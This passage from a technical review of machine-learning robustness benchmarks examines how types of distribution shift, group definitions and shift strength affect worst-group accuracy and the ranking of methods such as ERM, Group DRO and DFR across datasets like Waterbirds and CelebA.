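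Yang and colleagues say that attribute imbalance lowers a model's confidence on the rare attribute value through the attribute term. This happens only if the attribute also depends on the label. If 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds stood on land, the attribute term would be $0.9/0.9=1$ on land and $0.1/0.1=1$ on water. A model with unlimited data would then handle the rare background correctly, but a model with limited data may fail to learn what birds look like on water.

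### Measuring the type of shift

To measure a spurious correlation between attribute $A$ and label $Y$, Yang and colleagues use normalized mutual information. It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For imbalance they use normalized entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common and falls toward 0 as one value takes over:

$$\frac{2I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad \frac{H(Y)}{\log|\text{supp}(Y)|}.$$

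Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy and $|\text{supp}(Y)|$ is the number of values of $Y$ that occur. The same entropy formula applies to $A$. The only check for attribute generalization is whether the test data contain a group that is absent from training.

| Dataset | Mutual information | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Types of shift assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
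| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Spurious correlation |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Both imbalances |
| CheXpert | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Both imbalances |
| MIMICNotes | <0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
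| MIMIC-CXR | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute imbalance |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Both imbalances, attribute generalization |
| ImageNetBG | – | – | 1 | Attribute generalization |
| Living17 | – | – | 1 | Attribute generalization |

The assigned types do not follow a fixed cutoff. NICO++, with an entropy of 0.98, counts as class-imbalanced, but MIMIC-CXR, at 0.97, does not. The choice of measure also matters. Sagawa and colleagues adapted MultiNLI as a test of spurious correlation, but here it counts only as attribute-imbalanced. Its mutual information is well below CelebA's (0.04 against 0.11), but the two are much closer on Cramér's V (0.25 and 0.31), another measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. None of these measures shows whether a network can detect the attribute in the input, and a correlation is harmless if the network can't.

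### Where rebalancing helps

Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on the 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. In the default setting, the algorithms had no attribute labels. Existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and often did worse than ERM under attribute generalization.

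To find out why, they divided each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They trained each part in the ordinary way, with balanced sampling, or with larger weights on examples from small groups. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points:

| Type of shift | Classifier rebalanced | Feature extractor rebalanced |
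|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When classes are imbalanced, ordinary training biases the model toward the common label, and retraining the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class removes that bias. When the label is spuriously correlated with an attribute, the feature extractor has often learned useful core features, but the classifier relies too heavily on the attribute. Retraining the classifier can shift weight back to the core features.

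Attribute imbalance alone leaves the attribute term at 1, so there is no misleading preference in the classifier to correct. The difficulty is learning good features for the rare attribute value, which is consistent with the small gain from rebalancing the extractor. In attribute generalization, some groups have no training data, so reweighting cannot increase their contribution to the loss. A group $g$ with share $\alpha_g$ of the training data and weight $w_g$ contributes $w_g\alpha_gR_g(f)$ to the weighted loss, so its contribution is zero for any weight when $\alpha_g=0$.

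These results also partly reflect the experimental setup, in which methods without attribute labels balance classes instead. ImageNetBG and Living17 already have classes of equal size, so reweighting by class has no effect and scores exactly the same as ERM (76.8% and 27.7%). The classes in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR are also nearly equal in size. The 0.0 for attribute imbalance is therefore weak evidence about what balancing by attribute would achieve.

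Part of the gain on spurious correlation may come from correcting class imbalance, which three of the four datasets of this kind also have. CRT, which trains a model normally and then retrains its classifier with equal numbers of examples from each class, gains 7.2 points on Waterbirds, 12.0 on CelebA and 11.7 on CXRMultisite. It gains 1.0 on MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size.

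These differences are large enough that the choice of datasets can reverse a ranking. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced validation data, scores 89.0% on Waterbirds, 73.7% on CelebA and 75.8% on CheXpert, while ERM scores 69.1%, 57.6% and 41.7%. On average, DFR would lead ERM by 23.4 points on a suite of these three datasets but trail it by 2.2 points on a suite of MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and ImageNetBG.

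### Equal groups are not always the best target

Rebalancing methods usually aim for equal classes or groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether this is the only good target. Their main model has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both coded as $+1$ or $-1$, which gives four groups. The label and the attribute each produce a normally distributed feature. $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easily a classifier can predict the label and the attribute, respectively, from those features.

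For any mix of groups in the training data, the best linear classifier gives the attribute's feature some relative weight $\tau$ and adds an offset $b$. Its accuracy on the group with label $y$ and attribute $a$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1+ya\,\tau m_2+yb}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Groups of equal size give $\tau=b=0$, so the classifier ignores the attribute and scores $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$ on every group, or 92.1% when $m_1=2$. The same classifier is optimal whenever the classes are equal in size and the attribute is independent of the label. For example, a dataset with two types of bird could have 45% of its images showing each type on land and 5% showing each type on water. This pure attribute imbalance does no harm in a model that assumes fixed features and unlimited data. Other mixes come close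 to the optimum. Pan and colleagues computed the average accuracy over groups for $49^3$ mixes with $m_1=m_2=2$, and the best tenth all scored about 91.8% or more.

They then trained networks on 343 mixes from each of four image and text datasets. The best tenth included many unbalanced mixes, and some of these beat the balanced one. Earlier work had also found that equal groups need not be optimal, but it did so by training pilot models on many mixes. Pan and colleagues instead estimate $m_1$ and $m_2$ from a trained model and calculate which change in the mix would raise average accuracy over groups fastest.

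In a test with 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without resampling, 36.6% with oversampling to equal groups, and 54.1% with oversampling toward the calculated mix. The test used a starting mix for which the theory predicted a clear advantage, so the typical gain may be smaller. The reported results for undersampling to equal groups contain an error, because worst-group accuracy (83.7%) cannot be higher than the average over groups (77.7%).

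A benchmark that tests resampling only with equal groups may therefore underrate it.

### Different shifts in the same data

In SubpopBench, datasets with different types of shift also differ in their images, texts or patients, which makes the effect of the shift type hard to isolate. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) created several shifts within each of six image datasets. For each dataset, they chose a label and an attribute, such as shape and color in dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes. The training data had a spurious correlation between the label and the attribute, few examples of some attribute values, or no examples of them. The intended test distribution gave every combination of label and attribute equal weight.

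They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, and the best method changed with the shift:

- Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was CycleGAN augmentation, in which a separate network learns to redraw a training image with a different attribute value.
- When some attribute values were rare, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet worked best.
- When some values were absent, pretraining and the standard image alterations used in ImageNet training ranked highest.

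The results also varied between datasets with the same type of shift. On unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, image alterations or DANN, a method that trains a model to produce features that can't be used to tell which domain an image came from, worked best. On unseen cameras in iWildCam, changing the network architecture helped most. Random color changes were essential on two datasets of colored objects but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17.

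The choice of label can affect whether a benchmark separates methods. When Wiles and colleagues trained models to recognize dSprites shapes and tested them on unseen colors, the methods' scores differed. When the models instead had to identify the color of unseen shapes, every method scored almost perfectly, so a benchmark with only this second task could not rank the methods.

Wiles and colleagues concluded that a user cannot tell from the dataset alone which method will work best. They were more optimistic about progress over ERM than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were, mainly because pretraining and image alterations helped in many cases. Specialized domain generalization algorithms were rarely much better than simple image alterations.

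### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Wiles and colleagues could control the shifts because their datasets record the relevant attributes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, developed a way to estimate the type of shift when nobody has recorded them. They consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the test data. Let $\mathcal S$ be the feature values that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal T$ those that occur in both. They define

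$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures new or missing features, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the relation between familiar features and the label changes. Both range from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, given the image and its label, and then estimating the densities of the features it has learned.

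*OoD-Bench* tests its estimates of correlation shift and diversity shift on Colored MNIST. When the correlation between color and digit was 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the test data, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the estimated diversity shift was zero. When the correlation was the same in both but the test data had a new color, the estimated correlation shift was zero and the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. *OoD-Bench* also reports some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2's designers had tried to reproduce the original distribution.

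Ye and colleagues then compared 15 methods with ERM. They used PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 to represent diversity shift, and Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO (a separate collection from NICO++) to represent correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it scored above ERM's error range and lost a point for each on which it scored below that range.

| Method | Main idea | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
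|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Suppress the features that the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Match the distribution of features across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduce reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | Minimize average loss | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | Find features for which one classifier is optimal in every domain | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | Penalize differences in loss between domains | −1 | +1 |
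| GroupDRO | Give more weight to groups with high loss | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. The evidence about which method suits which shift is weaker, because the points don't reflect the size of the differences. SagNet gained a point on PACS by scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, because ERM's error range there rounds to zero. VREx and GroupDRO have positive scores for correlation shift only because of their results on Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues also selected models differently across datasets, using test-domain data for Colored MNIST and CelebA but training-domain data for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

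Colored MNIST can also decide a ranking by average accuracy. IRM scores 60.2% on this artificial dataset and ERM scores 29.9%, so IRM leads by 73.0% to 63.1% on average across the three correlation-shift datasets. Without Colored MNIST, ERM leads by 0.3 points on average across the two remaining datasets, which are photographic.

Researchers still use this division. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the label and some features.

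A larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found more agreement between shifts. It evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 source-target pairs from eight datasets, with over 100,000 models. Some pairs combined shifts, such as an unseen domain with a spurious correlation. Models that improved under one shift tended to improve under others, and simple image alterations gave the best overall performance.

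The ranking can still change, because a method can help under several shifts without being the best under each. The range of methods may also matter, since Jeon and colleagues included large pretrained models used without further training, while many methods in *OoD-Bench* score within a point or two of ERM. Large improvements may carry over between shifts more reliably than small ones.

### When the relation between features and label changes

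Yang et al. and Ye et al. both assume that some features keep a fixed relation to the label. This assumption often fails in tabular data because the columns leave out relevant circumstances. Suppose 60% of Californians of a certain age, education and occupation earn over $50,000, but only 30% of Puerto Ricans with the same entries do. The best prediction is "yes" in California and "no" in Puerto Rico, so a model given only those entries cannot make the best prediction in both places.

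To split the accuracy losses in WhyShift, Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $f$ be a model trained on source distribution $P$ and used on target $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be its expected losses at input $x$ when the label follows $P$ and $Q$. The method introduces a shared input distribution $S$, concentrated on inputs that are common in both places, and splits the increase in loss into three parts:

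$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{change in }X}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{change in }Y\mid X}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{change in }X}.$$

The middle term compares the two places on the same inputs, so it isolates the change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs. A change in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests methods on 7,650 source-target pairs from three datasets, also attributes how common these changes are in tabular data to missing variables. In images, by contrast, people usually give the same object the same label wherever it appears.

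Liu and colleagues then compared 22 methods, with 200 hyperparameter configurations each, on seven selected pairs. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight-line fit on source accuracy. The accuracy losses and the shares due to $Y\mid X$ are for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Task | Source → target | Accuracy loss (points) | Share due to $Y\mid X$ | $R^2$ |
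|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trip time | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
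| Income | Younger → older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

When the features account for most of the loss, models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy. The other five pairs do not support treating source accuracy as a reliable guide to the best model, though a researcher who tested only those two pairs might conclude that it is one. In another comparison starting from California, Liu and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.501 for South Dakota, where 65% of the loss came from $Y\mid X$, compared with 0.191 for Puerto Rico. But the $Y\mid X$ share is only loosely related to $R^2$. The taxi pair has the largest share but a higher $R^2$ than the accident pair.

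The ranking of methods also changed between pairs. Methods that combine many decision trees did well on the target in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did, so their advantage may come from a better fit to the source. Distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst case among distributions near the training data, were competitive on address changes, taxi trips and the younger-to-older shift, but did poorly elsewhere. The $Y\mid X$ shares for those three are 82%, 100% and 0%, so this share alone does not predict where such methods do well.

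Adding a missing variable can change the type of shift. Liu and colleagues suspected that language affected incomes in Puerto Rico, where Spanish predominates, so they added a column for English proficiency. XGBoost's accuracy loss from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, mostly because the part due to $Y\mid X$ shift shrank. The same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota.

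## How groups and domains are defined

A benchmark designer can change a worst-group score by dividing the test data differently, even if the images, labels and predictions stay the same. Yang and colleagues note that grouping by label alone gives the problem of class imbalance. Grouping by an attribute alone, such as gender, gives what fairness researchers call minimax fairness, which aims for the best result for the worst-off demographic group. Work on spurious correlations usually groups by both label and attribute, because a model that uses gender to predict hair color fails on particular combinations of the two.

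### Three divisions of CelebA

The table below divides the CelebA test set in each of these ways. The group sizes come from Jo and colleagues' counts. The accuracies in the last four rows are invented, and the other accuracies follow from them.

| Division | Group | Test images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Not blond | 17,302 | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| Label | Blond | 2,660 | 82.3% | 81.5% |
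| Attribute | Women | 12,247 | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Attribute | Men | 7,715 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| Both | Women, not blond | 9,767 | 95% | 93% |
| Both | Men, not blond | 7,535 | 99% | 96% |
| Both | Women, blond | 2,480 | 85% | 82% |
| Both | Men, blond | 180 | 45% | 75% |

The worst group is blond people when groups are defined by hair color, women when they are defined by gender, and blond men when they are defined by both. Model A is more accurate on men than on women, even though it does worst on blond men, because blond men are only 2.3% of the men. The ranking also depends on the grouping, since Model A leads on worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points with hair-color groups and by 2.2 points with gender groups, but trails by 30 points when the groups combine the two.

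Even when the groups are fixed, the group singled out can depend on the criterion. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) compares accuracy with a measure of how little statistical information each group provides. On CivilComments, accuracy is lowest for non-toxic comments that mention Black people (44.0%), but non-toxic comments that mention Muslims provide the least information (60.1% accuracy). On Waterbirds, accuracy is lowest for waterbirds on land (56.5%), but landbirds on land provide the least information (97.3% accuracy).

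### Coarse and fine groups

The accuracy on a group is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, so at least one part has accuracy no higher than the whole group's. Splitting groups can therefore lower a model's worst-group accuracy but can't raise it. Worst-group accuracy over the four groups in Waterbirds is not directly comparable with worst-group accuracy over the 16 in CivilComments.

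The 16 CivilComments groups are coarser than the original data, which have 24 identity annotations. Koh and colleagues merged some identities to estimate accuracy more reliably and left out psychiatric or mental illness because it had too few comments. Baseline accuracy seemed higher for that identity than for the others, so the omission probably did not affect the worst-group score. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports results for both the 16 groups and 72 groups that pair identities. Every method scored lower on the 72 groups, including one trained with group labels.

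Dividing the data into finer groups can also change the ranking of methods if some methods do badly on combinations that the coarse groups hide. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on datasets with $K$ classes and $K$ artistic styles, and therefore $K^2$ groups, for $K$ of 2, 4, 8 and 12. They used software to redraw photographs in each style. In training, each class appeared mostly in one style, and they kept only a fraction $\mu$ of the images in the other combinations. Simple balancing and methods that use group labels remained competitive, but the rankings changed as the number of groups grew.

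The number of groups is not the only thing that changes in this experiment. If all combinations start at the same size, the rare ones supply this share of the training data:

$$\frac{(K-1)\mu}{1+(K-1)\mu}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$, the share rises from 9% for $K=2$ to 52% for $K=12$, so the spurious correlation weakens as the number of groups grows. Mussard and colleagues also find that having more classes and groups implicitly reduces bias. Their results show that group structure affects rankings, but they do not isolate the effect of dividing the same data into more groups.

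Designers of domain generalization benchmarks also have to choose what counts as a domain. Camelyon17 treats each of its five hospitals as a domain, but its designers could have used each of the 50 tissue slides instead. A held-out slide would then usually come from a hospital the model had already seen, which would probably make the test easier.

### The groups a method trains on

Many methods also need groups during training, and these can differ from the groups used in the final score. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the training groups while keeping the evaluation groups fixed. They adapted MNIST digits, CheXpert X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments so that each had a binary label $Y$ and two binary attributes, $A$ and $S$. For the X-rays, $Y$ was whether the patient had fluid around the lungs, $A$ was whether they had a pacemaker,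 and $S$ was their sex.

In the training data, $A$ matched the label in 95% of examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. In the test data, all eight combinations of $Y$, $A$ and $S$ were equally common.

On validation data with the same correlation as the training data, the X-ray ERM model's accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced test data, the gaps were 5.2 and 22.0 points. A developer who saw only the validation results might have tried to fix the gap between the sexes, although the model's main fault was its reliance on pacemakers.

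Alloula and colleagues then trained models with different groupings. They used Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, and resampling, which draws equally from every group. The accuracies below are for the worse of the two $S$ groups, averaged over both methods and all four datasets.

| Training groups | Worst accuracy across $S$ | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 0.527 |
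| $S$ | 69.4% | 0.527 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 69.9% | 0.527 |
| Random | 69.3% | 0.527 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 0.113 |
| $A$ and $Y$, each group split at random | 77.8% | 0.113 |
| $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 79.2% | 0 |

For the worse $S$ group, the two methods beat ERM by 7.4 points when groups combined $A$ and $Y$, but scored slightly below ERM when groups were based on $S$. That shortfall is smaller than the standard deviation, but grouping by $S$ also reduced overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments, which included two other methods.

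The last column of the table helps to explain the pattern. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting, the values correspond to

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac18\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j},$$

which is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. (Alloula and colleagues write the divergence in the opposite direction, but their values match this one.) Changing the weights of the $S$ groups can't remove the spurious correlation, because $A$ matches the label in at least 80% of the examples in each. Groups that combine $A$ and $Y$ separate the examples that follow the correlation from those that contradict it, so a method can give the latter more weight.

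In practice, a developer may not know which attribute matters or what the test distribution will be. Alloula and colleagues tuned hyperparameters only for ERM, which may have disadvantaged the other methods.

In some experiments, splitting groups more finely had little effect, whether the split was random or used more specific identities in CivilComments. The results in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) are less reassuring. The paper compares training with one, two or more than ten groups for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and always measures the largest difference in true positive rate between the finest groups. Training on the finest groups did not always give the smallest difference, possibly because models overfit small groups.

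*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that, for some group left out of the group definitions, Group DRO either doesn't improve on ERM or allows a solution with a higher risk. A benchmark can't detect this if it uses the same groups for training and scoring.

### Groups found by algorithm

When nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, an algorithm can search for groups. Some methods give more weight to examples with high loss, but *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* points out that these may be mislabeled examples with nothing else in common. The paper's method considers only groups that a simple function of the input can pick out, such as pictures with a certain background.

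Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, measure how much closer an example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. They split the training data at the median of this margin and train the model to perform similarly on both halves. For two inferred groups, they prove that

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}\ge 1-\bar R-\sqrt{V}-\rho,$$

where the left side refers to the annotated groups, $\bar R$ is the average error on the inferred groups and $V$ is the variance of those two errors. Every annotated group must lie within a distance $\rho$ of some inferred group, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

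The guarantee is very weak for Waterbirds. Its 56 training images of waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of either half, so $\rho$ is at least 0.976 and the guaranteed accuracy is at most 2.3%. ProME still reaches 93.1% worst-group accuracy, after a second stage that refits the classifier on validation data with annotated groups. This result therefore does not show that the inferred groups can replace the annotated ones.

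An evaluator can also search for groups after training. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, look for simple rules, such as a range of ages combined with a range of cholesterol levels, that define a subgroup in which two populations have very different outcomes. They choose the subgroup $s$ that maximizes

$$G(s)^{\gamma}E(s)-\lambda C(s).$$

$G$ grows with the subgroup's share of both populations, and $E$ measures the difference in outcomes. $C$ measures how much outcomes still depend on other features within the subgroup. The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ control how much size and these other features count, so they affect which subgroup the search returns.

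In a heart disease dataset, men have a much higher rate of disease than women overall. The gap is wider at ages 45 to 55 and narrower at 56 to 62. Among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate, men and women have similarly high rates.

Xu and Vreeken also apply the method to differences in error between models. This could help find where one model beats another, but a search over many subgroups may find some that favor one model only by chance. Anyone ranking models on such a subgroup should confirm the difference on new data.

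### Shifts inside a minority group

The case for worst-group accuracy assumes that the distribution within each group is the same in training and test data. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when it is not. In their shifted version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wear glasses, but all those in the test data do. In shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in the training data and seabirds in the test data. In shifted Colored MNIST, they rotated the minority group's test digits by 90°.

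The paper's own method extends Group DRO. For each training example, it considers the worst change to the network's internal features within a radius of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. Smaller groups therefore get a larger radius. In Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times the radius for landbirds on land.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on the original and shifted data. LISA mixes pairs of training examples. PDE starts with a group-balanced subset and adds the remaining data in stages.

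| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 89.3 → 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 → 42.9 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 89.3 → 60.6 |
| DFR, using training data | 59.8 → 28.0 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 80.7 → 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 → 65.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 91.0 → 56.3 |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6 → 71.8 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 90.4 → 72.1 |

PDE lost 34.7 percentage points on CelebA and fell from first place to fourth. Its score under the shift has a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs, so its rank relative to Group DRO and LISA is uncertain. The hierarchical method's lead is larger, but Jo and colleagues designed these shifts to test the weakness their method addresses and used a special procedure to tune the method's radius for them.

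The type of shift in CelebA depends on how the groups are defined. With four groups, based on hair color and gender, blond men appear in both training and test, so it looks like a subpopulation shift. If the groups were also split by glasses, blond men with glasses would have no training examples, and reweighting could not help them.

The original Waterbirds dataset mislabels three land species, the Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds, so a model that classifies them correctly loses accuracy. Jo and colleagues corrected these labels when they built the shifted version. As a result, Group DRO and the hierarchical method unexpectedly seem to do better on the shifted version than on the original. After the same correction was made to the original data, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% for Group DRO and from 90.8% to 95.1% for the hierarchical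 method. Both are higher than the scores on the shifted version.

The correction changed these scores by 3.5 and 4.3 points, while the five methods span only 1.6 points on the original labels. Small differences on uncorrected Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Jo and colleagues report corrected results for only two methods, so the order of the other three on the corrected labels is unknown.

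### When a gap is not the method's fault

Even with sensible groups and correct labels, a low score on one group may be unavoidable. For example, a medical test might give each patient a risk of disease that means the same thing in two groups. In the first group, half of the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%. In the second, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 60%. The most accurate classifier predicts disease when the risk is above 50%. It is right for 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second, and more data or a different learning method can't close the gap without making predictions for the first group worse.

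In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine when models that predict as well as the available inputs allow also perform equally across groups. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of the settings they study.

To find out whether some variable $V$ explains a gap, they reweight the whole population to match group $a$'s distribution of $V$. If $m$ is the performance measure and $M_a$ is its average over the reweighted population, they calculate

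$$T_a=\mathbb E[m\mid A=a]-M_a.$$

A value near zero means that $V$ can account for the difference. In the medical example, $T_a$ is zero for both groups when $V$ is the risk.

The right choice of $V$ depends on how the groups differ. The features can explain the gap under covariate shift between the groups, and the label can explain it under label shift if the model does not use group membership. When the relation between features and label differs in some other way, neither variable alone is enough. In US Census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that features explained gaps between racial and ethnic groups better when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, giving the model race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

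$T_a$ can be zero even when the model is poor. Suppose a classifier predicts the less likely outcome for people with risks of 40% and 60%, so it is right for only 40% of the second group. $T_a$ is still zero, because the reweighted population contains the same mix of risks. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such comparisons can fail to distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by a poorly fitted model.

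Selection bias is harder to detect. Suppose a hospital archive contains all women's records and all healthy men's records, but only half of the records of men with a disease. Men with a true risk of 50% then appear to have a risk of 33%. A model that learns this figure will look accurate on test data from the same archive but underestimate the risk for men elsewhere. An evaluator can't detect this error from the archive alone and has to know or assume how the records were selected.

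To attribute a gap to the method, an evaluator must therefore assume that the test data represent the people the model will be used on and that the labels are equally reliable in every group. The evaluator also needs some reason to think that the available inputs allow a smaller gap. Comparing two methods on the same group requires fewer assumptions, because methods with the same inputs have the same limit on accuracy. But a group with a low limit can hide progress on other groups. In the medical example, no method can score above 60% on the worst group, so raising accuracy on the first group from 70% to 90% would not change worst-group accuracy.

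A wrong diagnosis is just as harmful to patients in the second group, whatever causes the gap. A hospital might reasonably refuse to use the classifier for them, or pay for a more informative test. The 60% limit applies only to the current inputs. Better inputs could raise it, just as information about English proficiency removed most of the accuracy loss between California and Puerto Rico.

A performance gap between groups can still be unfair when it has a statistical explanation. Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal social conditions can produce the health differences that make one group harder to predict, and that even an accurate model can widen disparities. They recommend using adjusted comparisons alongside ordinary group scores, which still show how often the model is wrong for each group.

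## How strong the shift is and which domain is held out

After choosing a type of shift, a benchmark designer still has to decide how far the test data should be from the training data. Most benchmarks test only one or a few shift strengths. In Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the bird type in a fixed 95% of training images. ImageNet-C has five severities, but its official score adds up the errors across them. If the accuracy curves of two methods cross as the shift gets stronger, their ranking depends on the strength tested, and an average over strengths hides the crossing.

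### Accuracy as noise increases

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) compared methods over a wide range of shift strengths. As they note, Shi and colleagues (2022) had already tested three strengths of spurious correlation and found that the advantage of methods that learn features without labels over supervised ones grew as the shift got stronger. Li and colleagues built series of datasets in which a single kind of shift grows step by step. NoisyMNIST adds random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, with a standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.8 for pixel values between 0 and 1. RotatedMNIST turns the digits by up to 80° in steps of 10°. LowLightCIFAR10 makes small photographs darker and grainier, as a camera does in poor light. The levels only rank the test sets within a series by strength of shift, so one step of noise is not comparable with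 one step of rotation.

They trained ERM and more than 20 domain generalization algorithms on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using 20 combinations of hyperparameters and starting weights for each algorithm. The table shows accuracy at the fourth, fifth and sixth noise levels for a small convolutional network (CNN) and for ResNet-50. Each figure is the average of an algorithm's three best models at the fourth level. SD penalizes large network outputs, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and CAD discourages features that reveal an image's domain.

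| Method | CNN, noise 0.32 | CNN, 0.40 | CNN, 0.48 | ResNet-50, 0.32 | ResNet-50, 0.40 | ResNet-50, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| SD | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

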